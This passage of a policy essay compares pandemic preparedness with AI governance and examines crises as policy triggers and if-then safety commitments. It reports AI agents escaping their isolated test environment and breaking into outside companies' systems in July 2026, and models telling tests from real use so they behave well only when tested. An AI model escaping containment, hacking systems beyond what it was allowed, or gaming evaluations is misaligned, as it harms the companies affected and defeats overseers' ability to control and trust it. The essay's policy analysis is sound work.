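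That calculation counts all the economic damage as a cost of the restrictions, but the virus would have caused some of it anyway, because many frightened people would have stayed at home without an order. Even a third of the cost would be almost four times the usual limit. But the high cost is mostly an argument against long restrictions. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week sooner would have cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

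### Panic and neglect

Hallett found that none of the four governments had planned for imposing or lifting a lockdown, although experts had warned of a pandemic for years. Public health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest until the next one.

American budgets show the cycle. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million in 2002 to prepare for emergencies. By 2019 that funding had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half as much after inflation. Funding for a companion hospital programme fell from about $515 million in 2004 to $265 million. In March 2020 Congress approved $8.3 billion of emergency money for the coronavirus within two weeks of the White House's request, and then approved far more. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion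 over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress didn't provide it.

International rules have been slower still. The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but it is not yet in force. They left one of the hardest questions to a later annex: how countries that share samples of a new pathogen will get a share of the resulting vaccines. Nobody can sign the agreement until the member states adopt that annex, which they aimed to do by May 2026. After that, 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Even on that schedule, signing could not have begun until six years after the pandemic did. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote that March that the agreement's guidance on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness was either missing or non-binding.

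### Where preparation paid

Preparation made a large difference during Covid in places that had kept it up. SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, hit Taiwan in 2003, and the government set up a national epidemic command centre the following year. On 31 December 2019, Taiwanese inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan had recorded seven Covid deaths by the end of 2020.

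After MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new diagnostic tests in an emergency. It approved the first Covid test on 4 February 2020, early in Britain's lost month. South Korea, with 52 million people, recorded about 900 Covid deaths that year, while the UK, with 67 million, recorded more than 70,000.

Preparation doesn't fully explain why Taiwan and South Korea did well. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and people in both places were used to wearing masks. Hong Kong had also suffered badly from SARS, yet about 9,000 people died there in early 2022, when Omicron reached elderly residents who had refused or put off vaccination.

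Outside experts also found it hard to tell which countries were ready. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. Both had excellent laboratories and written plans, but their leaders reacted late to COVID-19.

Vaccines are better evidence, because researchers had done much of the work before they knew which disease they would use it against. While developing vaccines against MERS, they learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that provokes the best immune response. They had also developed a way to deliver genetic instructions as messenger RNA that stays largely the same when the instructions change. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, the day Britain introduced its voluntary measures. Britain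 began vaccinating the public that December. The previous fastest vaccine to develop, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

### The argument from analogy

The usual argument for applying this record to AI has three steps:

1. Pandemics and advanced AI share certain features. The danger can grow quickly, early warnings appear, and milder cases come first.
2. Those features made it worthwhile to prepare for pandemics.
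3. So it will be worthwhile to prepare for AI.

Lessons from pandemic preparedness apply to AI policy only if AI shares the features of pandemics that made preparation worthwhile, and has no other feature that cancels the benefit.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020). She was responding to the hope that a "slow takeoff" would be easier to manage than a sudden one. By the definition she uses, world output in a slow takeoff doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Institutions would then have time to learn from experience, act on warnings and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that institutions had all three opportunities during Covid-19 and that most wasted them. Unless institutions improve,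 she isn't sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a sudden one.

Some readers thought she had compared the pandemic to the wrong scenario, because the virus appeared suddenly in a world that wasn't thinking about it. She replied that the response during 2020 is more like an AI takeoff lasting months, while countries' readiness before 2020 is the better comparison for a slow takeoff. The distinction is useful because governments can prepare badly for ten years and still respond well in a crisis, or the reverse.

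### Do the shared features hold?

Infections and AI capabilities can both grow exponentially, but at very different speeds. English infections doubled about every four days in mid-March 2020, while METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months. Britain's week of delay therefore allowed about as many doublings as seven or eight months would for AI. People may underestimate either kind of growth because of exponential growth bias.

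Each new infection carries roughly the same risk of death as the last, so twice as many infections mean about twice as many deaths. An AI model's time horizon has no such fixed relation to harm. Knock and colleagues could therefore estimate how many deaths a week's delay caused, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI.

AI develops more slowly than a pandemic spreads, which gives governments more options. One reader of Krakovna's post pointed out that most institutions had acted on Covid within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for a gradual AI takeoff. The same reader worried that, without an obvious crisis, nothing would push governments to act that quickly. The second point seems stronger, since Congress has had far more than two months to pass a law on frontier models and has not done so.

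The comparison is weaker for early warnings. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, but Krakovna notes that most didn't use it. People who urged early action seemed to be panicking, while those who dismissed the threat seemed prudent, and the same could easily happen with AI. But doctors in Wuhan were treating the same virus that later reached London, whereas an AI incident shows only what one system did in one setting. When an internal OpenAI model got onto the open internet and hacked other companies, some people could reasonably see an early loss of control and others a security lapse that better isolation would have prevented, a kind of dispute that governments don't have to settle before stocking up on masks.

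Only some of the lessons from milder cases last. Krakovna says that the lessons of SARS didn't carry over well to Covid, partly because people could spread the new virus without symptoms. Airport fever checks made sense for SARS because patients were usually visibly ill by the time they were most infectious, but the checks missed many people with Covid. Taiwan's command centre and South Korea's emergency approval of tests were useful against both diseases because they didn't depend on how the virus behaved. Similarly, a filter that stops a chatbot from describing how to make a poison is little help against an AI agent that breaks into a network, but a team that can test any new model within days would be useful against both threats.

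One critic of Krakovna's argument expected AI to be easier in this respect. The causes of misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might stay the same as models become more capable, even if the consequences get worse. Developers could then study the problem in weak systems and solve it before building strong ones. Other readers doubted this, since the strongest systems might fail in ways weaker ones never do. Nobody can settle the question until stronger systems exist, which is a reason not to rely entirely on lessons from today's incidents.

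Governments can improve with practice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four UK governments handled the Delta variant in 2021 better than the earlier waves. Reviewing her post later, Krakovna thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, although some, including Britain and Canada, banned travel after the variant was already spreading at home.

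### Where AI differs

Early restrictions are harder to adopt for AI than they were for the coronavirus in 2020, because the danger may be a company's main product. The company's owners, employees and customers all lose something if the government restricts it. No company sold the virus, and although airlines and pubs lobbied against restrictions, none of them wanted more infections. Ministers could therefore agree that the virus was bad.

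On the other hand, a government can order a company to stop. For now, the few firms that can afford to train a frontier model decide whether to build the next one. Nobody had that kind of control over the virus. One of Krakovna's readers therefore compared AI safety with preventing a pandemic instead of responding to one. This advantage is weaker if several companies reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, because one careless firm can undo the others' caution. It is also weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because people can then copy the model freely.

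AI also brings large benefits. Covid-19 had none, yet people still argued bitterly over the harm done by lockdowns. Measures to slow AI would do some harm of their own too, and they would also delay medical research, better software and whatever else the models would have done. Policymakers can only guess at both the harm a slowdown would prevent and the benefits that would be lost.

Many threats from AI involve people or systems that can adapt on purpose. Viruses also change in response to immunity, and Omicron infected many vaccinated people, but mutation involves no planning. Criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and companies can train their models to score well on whatever test a regulator adopts. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass. Another of Krakovna's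 readers raised a political version of this worry, that a dangerous AI system could find human allies who would block a response.

Officials in 2020 also agreed on what to count. They missed many infections, but hospital admissions and deaths were hard to overlook, and a reproduction number below one meant that the epidemic was shrinking. AI policy has incident reports, benchmark scores and time horizons, but there is no agreement on which of them tracks danger or what value would count as safe.

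AI also has no agreed equivalent of a vaccine. Governments could lift the lockdowns of early 2021 as vaccination protected more people. Hallett criticised all four governments for entering the first lockdown without a strategy for leaving it. A long restriction on AI development would have a worse version of this problem, because researchers can't yet say what discovery would make it safe to lift.

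AI threats are more varied than pandemic threats, as AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argues in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Pandemic threats all involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well. AI threats include a terrorist using a chatbot, a foreign developer that ignores safeguards and a system that escapes human control. Each needs different experts, and a plan for one may be useless for the others.

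Chatham House treats Covid-19 as the failure that AI governance should avoid, because even a disaster on that scale produced few lasting international arrangements. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, while the WHO had no power to enforce anything. Rivalry between the United States and China already makes AI policy look similar. The WHO at least existed before the pandemic began, whereas AI has no international body of similar standing.

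### Which lessons carry over

Standing capacity is the part of pandemic preparedness that carries over best to AI, because it proved useful in public health even when planners had expected a different disease. Policymakers could build it for AI without agreeing on which threat will arrive first. It would mean testers with a legal right to examine new models, security staff who can protect a hospital's network, and officials who know whom to call at each developer.

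Wasil suggests creating an AI counterpart to the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after Covid-19. The office advises the president directly, and its job includes working out which agency is responsible for what. Wasil wrote when Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, but he found a gap in it that is still worth closing: the order required tests for dangerous capabilities without settling what the government should do if a test found one.

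By 2025 the Trump administration had left the pandemic office almost without staff, though the law creating it still stood. An AI office could decline in the same way after a few years without an emergency. Multi-year funding and regular work between emergencies would help prevent this. For example, a team that tests every new frontier model has work to do each month, and legislators can see what they are paying for.

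AI policy can also borrow the practice of running exercises, provided that someone has to fix the problems they reveal. In 2016 the UK rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans were inadequate. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Wasil proposes AI scenarios such as a whistleblower reporting that people can use a public model to develop a new biological weapon, or a system that starts to automate AI research. Working through one would take officials a day or two and would show whether anyone had the authority to act and how long it would take to reach them.

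Surveillance needs more redesign to work for AI. A health agency can track a virus by testing sewage, but much of the best evidence about AI is inside the companies that build it, so governments need reporting duties and inspectors to get it. They also need several measures instead of one case count, because they can learn little about biological weapons from a rise in AI-assisted hacking. Ordinary disease surveillance works unchanged for one AI risk, an engineered outbreak, because it can detect a pathogen whether or not AI helped to design it.

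The lesson about early restrictions does not hold as a general rule. In March 2020 modellers knew roughly how fast infections were doubling and could see within weeks whether a measure had worked. Without comparable knowledge about AI, governments cannot use the 48% figure to estimate what a restriction would save or to decide which activity to restrict.

A narrower lesson may still apply to AI, which is that light measures taken early can make heavy ones unnecessary. Hallett thinks earlier voluntary restrictions might have spared Britain its first lockdown. An AI developer might similarly hold back one model for a few weeks while outside testers look for a specific danger, then release it if they find nothing. This works only if people trust the test. Such tests are easier to build for hacking, where a model either breaks into the target system or doesn't, than for loss of control, where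 good behaviour during the test may be misleading.

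## Does a crisis produce policy, and is it good policy?

Taiwan set up its epidemic command centre after SARS, and South Korea changed its law on diagnostic tests after MERS. Both were readier for Covid-19 because an earlier disease had frightened them. Many people in AI policy expect governments to repeat this pattern and take no serious action until there is a crisis. A first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computer systems.

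### How events change policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition in the 1990s so that researchers could compare cases. Under his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers. The timing matters because officials who find out first can play a problem down before anyone asks about it.

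A policy window is a short period in which a government can adopt a proposal that was stuck. Kingdon thought that three things, which usually develop separately, have to come together: people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and politicians are willing to act. For example, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency like the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2007. The banking collapse of 2008 made the problem obvious, and that November's election gave Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in Congress, which created the bureau in 2010. Without the election, the collapse might well not have led to such an agency. Windows can also open without a disaster, for example when a new government takes office or a law is about to expire.

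A warning shot is a smaller harm that provides evidence of a larger danger. A focusing event attracts attention, and an event can be one without being the other. In November 1975 a reactor near Leningrad partly melted and released radioactive material. The accident exposed weaknesses that later contributed to the explosion of a reactor of the same type at Chernobyl. But Soviet authorities kept the accident secret, so it warned only a few engineers and did not become a focusing event.

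### What past crises changed

A crisis may be the only thing that can break the deadlock over international AI rules, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House. They compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concluded that the outcome depends on four factors:

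- Leaders describe the event as a shared threat and not as somebody's isolated failure.
- Someone has the authority to decide quickly, and others accept it.
- Institutions already exist that can carry out the decision.
- The main players have compatible interests, so the reform survives after the emergency.

The table gives the timing for the financial crisis and for two events that they mention only briefly, Chernobyl and the September 11 attacks.

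| Crisis | First binding measure | Slower reform |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two treaties on notifying and helping other countries, after 5 months | Convention on Nuclear Safety, after 8 years |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, after 45 days | Law ending bulk collection of phone records, after nearly 14 years |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Bank rescue act, after 18 days | Dodd-Frank Act, after 22 months |

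After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to warn one another about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Chatham House credits the disaster with overcoming Cold War tensions that had blocked binding agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments somewhere to negotiate, and diplomats could start from the voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance it had published in 1984 and 1985. Agreeing on how to run reactors safely was much harder. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

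The financial crisis shows a similar difference between emergency action and lasting reform. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue in less than three weeks, even though the House rejected the first version. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision of banks, took 22 months, and many of its rules took years longer. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 by strengthening an existing forum. Chatham House thinks the response worked partly because every major economy was suffering at once and central banks understood how the crisis spread. But poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

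The WannaCry attack led to less policy change. In May 2017, this ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the National Health Service (NHS) £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, and within a year the government promised the NHS £150 million for better security. Chatham House finds that the attack produced very little international governance, because no institution had the job of responding.

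It is also easy to give WannaCry too much credit. New legal duties on cybersecurity, which covered much of the health service, took effect in Britain in May 2018, almost exactly a year after the attack. They implemented an EU directive from 2016, before the attack happened.

A crisis can fail to produce a law even when a popular proposal is ready. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators had a bill ready to extend background checks on gun buyers, and in polls about nine in ten Americans supported the idea. The bill got 54 votes the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. Federal AI bills face the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate.

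Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and Jim Sensenbrenner, who introduced it in the House, later criticised it. The act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. The government later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme exceeded what the law allowed. Sensenbrenner then sponsored the law that ended it.

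Congress had set that section to expire at the end of 2005 but kept renewing it until 2020. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, but fear can still lead them to renew it.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately left off. Its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test connected to the internet.

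The intrusion was a clear warning shot, but it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event less well because the victims were technology companies and nobody died. The public also heard about the break-in before anyone outside OpenAI could say that AI agents from a leading developer had done it.

The main developments in American policy over the following months were these:

- On 25 September, after a summit with China, the United States announced a channel through which the two governments could contact each other about AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).
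- On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026).
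- On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.
- On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- On 4 December, legislators still had no clear consensus on what a federal AI law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that each company promises under the accord. The company's staff will monitor what its models can do during training and use, and try to make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it again. A board committee of independent members will receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

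The promise about hacking closely fits July's intrusion. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out standards at their own meetings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for Axios as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord also created no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

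An outside auditor is still better than a company auditing itself, if the auditor can see internal models and report its findings publicly. The accord leaves each company to arrange those terms.

### What the voters were saying

The election gave Democrats a large majority, but it is hard to read as a verdict on rogue AI agents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites this figure as evidence that AI mattered. But the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter who feared losing control of AI and a voter who feared a higher electricity bill could give the same answer.

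The second worry was probably more common. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. The economy mattered far more than either worry. In CBS News' election-day exit poll results (2026), about nine in ten voters named the cost of living as a major factor. A later CBS News analysis (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, whose tariffs and military action against Iran most voters disliked.

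Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger AI rules, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). His estimate seems fair, given that he would have liked to rank AI higher.

An AP-NORC poll in September also found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Without answers to the same question from before July, nobody can tell how much of that concern came from the intrusion.

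### What did the intrusion cause?

A measure that follows an event may already have been in development. To judge whether the event prompted it, readers can check whether the measure existed beforehand, whether its sponsors mention the event, and whether its wording would have applied to what happened.

Several of the year's most important measures fail the first check. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law, SB 315, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, which loosened the rules, took effect on 27 July, about two weeks after the intrusion, but the European Commission had proposed it the previous November. The FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI admitted responsibility, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). The White House's new clearinghouse for AI-discovered security flaws dates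 from 14 July and came out of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, although it looks like a response to the break-in.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, but it grew out of a 269-page draft they had released on 4 June (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft already required audits and incident reports. They split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The intrusion may have brought some of those bills forward by a few weeks, but it didn't supply their main ideas.

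Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill wouldn't have covered the intrusion, although the timing suggests a direct response. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents got out during a test and used an unreleased model. The sponsors had probably written most of the bill earlier and then chose a favorable week to introduce it.

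The new caucus is the clearest effect, though it has no formal powers. Its founders said the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, even though the White House opposed binding rules. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind.

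The accord is more likely than the FRONTIER Act to be an effect of the Hugging Face intrusion, because it includes a promise about hacking. But the White House was already negotiating voluntary standards with developers before the intrusion, and Amodei's September call for a slowdown and the other incidents that summer added to the pressure. The US–China channel is also a plausible response to the intrusion. It resembles the first treaties after Chernobyl, since governments can agree to tell each other about accidents long before they agree on how to prevent them. No public evidence shows how much either side had the intrusion in mind.

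The intrusion did more to put AI on Congress's agenda than to change the law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found that states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law on 2 December. By the date of AP's article, 141 days had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure, slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double at the 131-day rate. That is too soon to call the response a failure, since Dodd-Frank was still almost a year and a half away at the same point after Lehman's collapse.

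Chatham House's four factors would have predicted roughly this result. People disagreed about whether the intrusion was a loss of control or a security lapse, which weakened the sense of a shared threat. The companies that suffered were mostly American, so other governments had less reason to act. But cybersecurity already has experts and agencies, and legislators have turned to them. In November House Republicans introduced four bills built around the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would create a board that could investigate serious cyber and AI incidents and recommend improvements, but not regulate. The proposal is modest, but an official account of what went wrong would be useful whichever law Congress eventually wants.

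### Will nothing happen until there is a crisis?

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. California, New York and the EU passed laws on frontier models without an AI disaster. The Trump administration was also more active in June 2026, before the intrusion, than at almost any earlier time. It asked developers to submit models for voluntary review, restricted exports of two Anthropic models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) call this an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

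In May, Anthropic showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how its Mythos model could find flaws in software. The demonstration may have contributed to the June order, though nobody has shown that it did. Letting officials watch a dangerous capability in a controlled setting is a far safer way to persuade them than waiting for someone to misuse it.

The narrower prediction that governments won't agree on binding international limits without a crisis is more plausible. Wilkinson and colleagues say that durable international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. But their evidence can't settle whether a crisis is necessary, because they studied three crises and no agreements that governments reached without one. The United States and the Soviet Union reached such an agreement in 1967, when they joined a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either had put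 one there. That treaty didn't require either country to give up much, though, and limits on frontier AI would require the United States and China to give up more.

Even if the prediction is right, campaigners shouldn't necessarily wait for a crisis. Waiting works only if the first serious crisis leaves people able to respond. They likely could respond after a hacking attack, because such attacks vary in size and most of the damage is repairable. The first attack with an engineered pathogen may leave people unable to respond. Nobody knows whether a serious loss of control over an AI system would follow smaller ones. Even a perfect law passed a month after a crisis would not help the people who had already died, and anyone who hopes for a useful crisis should take those deaths into account.

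Waiting also works only if attention lasts long enough to produce a law. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. By then much of Washington was occupied with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal gave new momentum to chip export restrictions. AP found that it made legislators feel more urgency about AI generally, so it may have helped safety bills too. But the most immediate action shifted towards keeping chips from China, which would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

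Public interest often disappears before a reform is secure. In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest parts of Dodd-Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, though economists disagree about how much the exemption contributed. AI is also difficult to legislate for because it changes while the legislature works. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double more than five times between an incident and the resulting law, assuming the law took as long as Dodd-Frank.

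When legislators act in a hurry, they usually take a proposal that someone has already written, and it may solve a different problem. The June order invited developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require a 30-day review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviewing models before release is reasonable, but OpenAI's agents caused trouble during testing, before such a review would have been required.

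Companies can also use a policy window to pursue something they already wanted. The technology industry had been trying to override state AI laws for more than a year, and the June draft would have blocked for three years state rules on how developers build models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. A crisis law that stopped the states from acting and then failed to keep pace with AI could leave the public less protected than before.

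Frightened politicians may also choose rules that are too blunt. The export restrictions in June forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. Legislators from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for them, and a company that used the models sued. The episode did little lasting damage because it was short, but legislation passed in the same mood would be harder to undo.

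Blunt measures aren't always mistakes, though. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model within days. The grounding was expensive, but its purpose was clear. American regulators let the planes fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software behind the crashes. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, makes a similar case for halting all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But it would be harder to decide when to end an AI pause, because investigators could identify what was wrong with the 737 MAX, while nobody has an equivalent list of repairs for frontier AI.

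### Writing the proposal before the crisis

A better response to the prediction is to prepare. If a crisis favors finished proposals, people who want good rules should write them before it happens. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend treaty texts that governments could adopt in parts, along with agreed limits on what AI systems may do. They also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and officials in rival countries to know one another beforehand. They warn that without preparation, governments will still respond to a crisis, but the result "may be badly designed and prone to failure".

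The advice to prepare proposals before a crisis has good historical support. The nuclear agency's voluntary guidelines came before Chernobyl, and Warren's proposal came before the banking collapse. But a ready draft doesn't guarantee a good law. The Justice Department had already prepared many of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Preparation helps companies and security agencies as much as it helps safety campaigners, and companies can usually afford more lawyers.

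A draft also needs a suitable opportunity to pass. Because Trump could veto a strong AI bill, Wiblin suggests starting with measures that already appeal to both parties, such as protecting models from theft, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass, like those that fund the government. Legislators are already trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But a few pages inside a huge bill may get little scrutiny, which is how the House came to pass a ban on state AI laws in 2025.

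Publishing a draft early is the best protection against that, because critics can find its faults before the pressure to pass it becomes intense. Civil society groups, safety advocates and trade unions objected to the June draft's three-year block on state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of her rewrite, which leaves stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The election had given her more leverage, so the objections were not the only reason for the change. She had still not published the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether its definitions would cover an accident like the one in July.

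## Rules written in advance that take effect on a trigger

A law drafted before a crisis still has to get through a legislature during one. A trigger-based rule avoids this because a government or company adopts it beforehand, and it requires a stated action once a stated condition is met. American stock exchanges have such a rule. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, without anyone having to meet first. This happened four times in March 2020.

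A trigger mainly shortens the decision part of policy lag, because legislators have already argued about the response. Deciding took 38 of the AI Act's 63 months, so a trigger could save a lot of time. It can also shorten implementation, since companies know what they may have to do and can prepare. Officials still have to recognise that the condition holds and then enforce the rule. Legislators also have to work out the response before the event, and that work is wasted if they prepared for the wrong one.

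Like Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint, a trigger can win support from people who disagree about how likely a danger is. But some of that support is weak because it comes from those who don't expect the rule to take effect. A company that doubts its models will ever help anyone build a biological weapon can promise to stop if they do without expecting to lose anything, but it may be less willing to stop when a test comes back positive.

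### The six parts of a trigger

A complete rule has six parts, and leaving one out usually gives somebody a way around it:

- The indicator is what people measure, such as a share index or a model's score on a hacking test. Without one, they have to argue during the emergency about whether the condition holds.
- The threshold is the value at which the rule takes effect. "Dangerous hacking ability" is too loose, since every company can conclude that its own model falls just short.
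- Someone has to decide that the model has crossed the threshold. If the rule names nobody, each agency can wait for another to go first. A company that decides for itself has an obvious reason to say no.
- The required action is what happens next. This was the part that Wasil found missing from Biden's executive order.
- Verification means that an outsider checks whether the action took place. Otherwise a company could announce a pause in training and carry on under a different project name.
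- The lifting condition states when the restriction ends. Without it, a temporary measure can last for years, or end as soon as the news moves on.

### Company promises and what became of them

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written while he was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is an influential account of triggers that AI companies set for themselves. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model's release or development until they are ready. In one of his examples, the trigger is a model's ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer must then make sure that customers can't easily get this help.

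Karnofsky mainly argued that such a promise places little burden on developers while models are harmless, so nobody has to slow down over a risk that may never appear. He hoped that voluntary commitments would give regulators tested practices to copy. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company the following year.

Anthropic had published the first commitment of this kind in September 2023, including a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The system worked when the required action was not too burdensome. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices obtain chemical or biological weapons. It activated the stricter protections its policy had described in advance and released the model the same day.

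Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. But the exception covers most situations in which a pause would matter. By late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch index, so neither company had a significant lead.

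OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. The April 2025 version required safeguards before the company released a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

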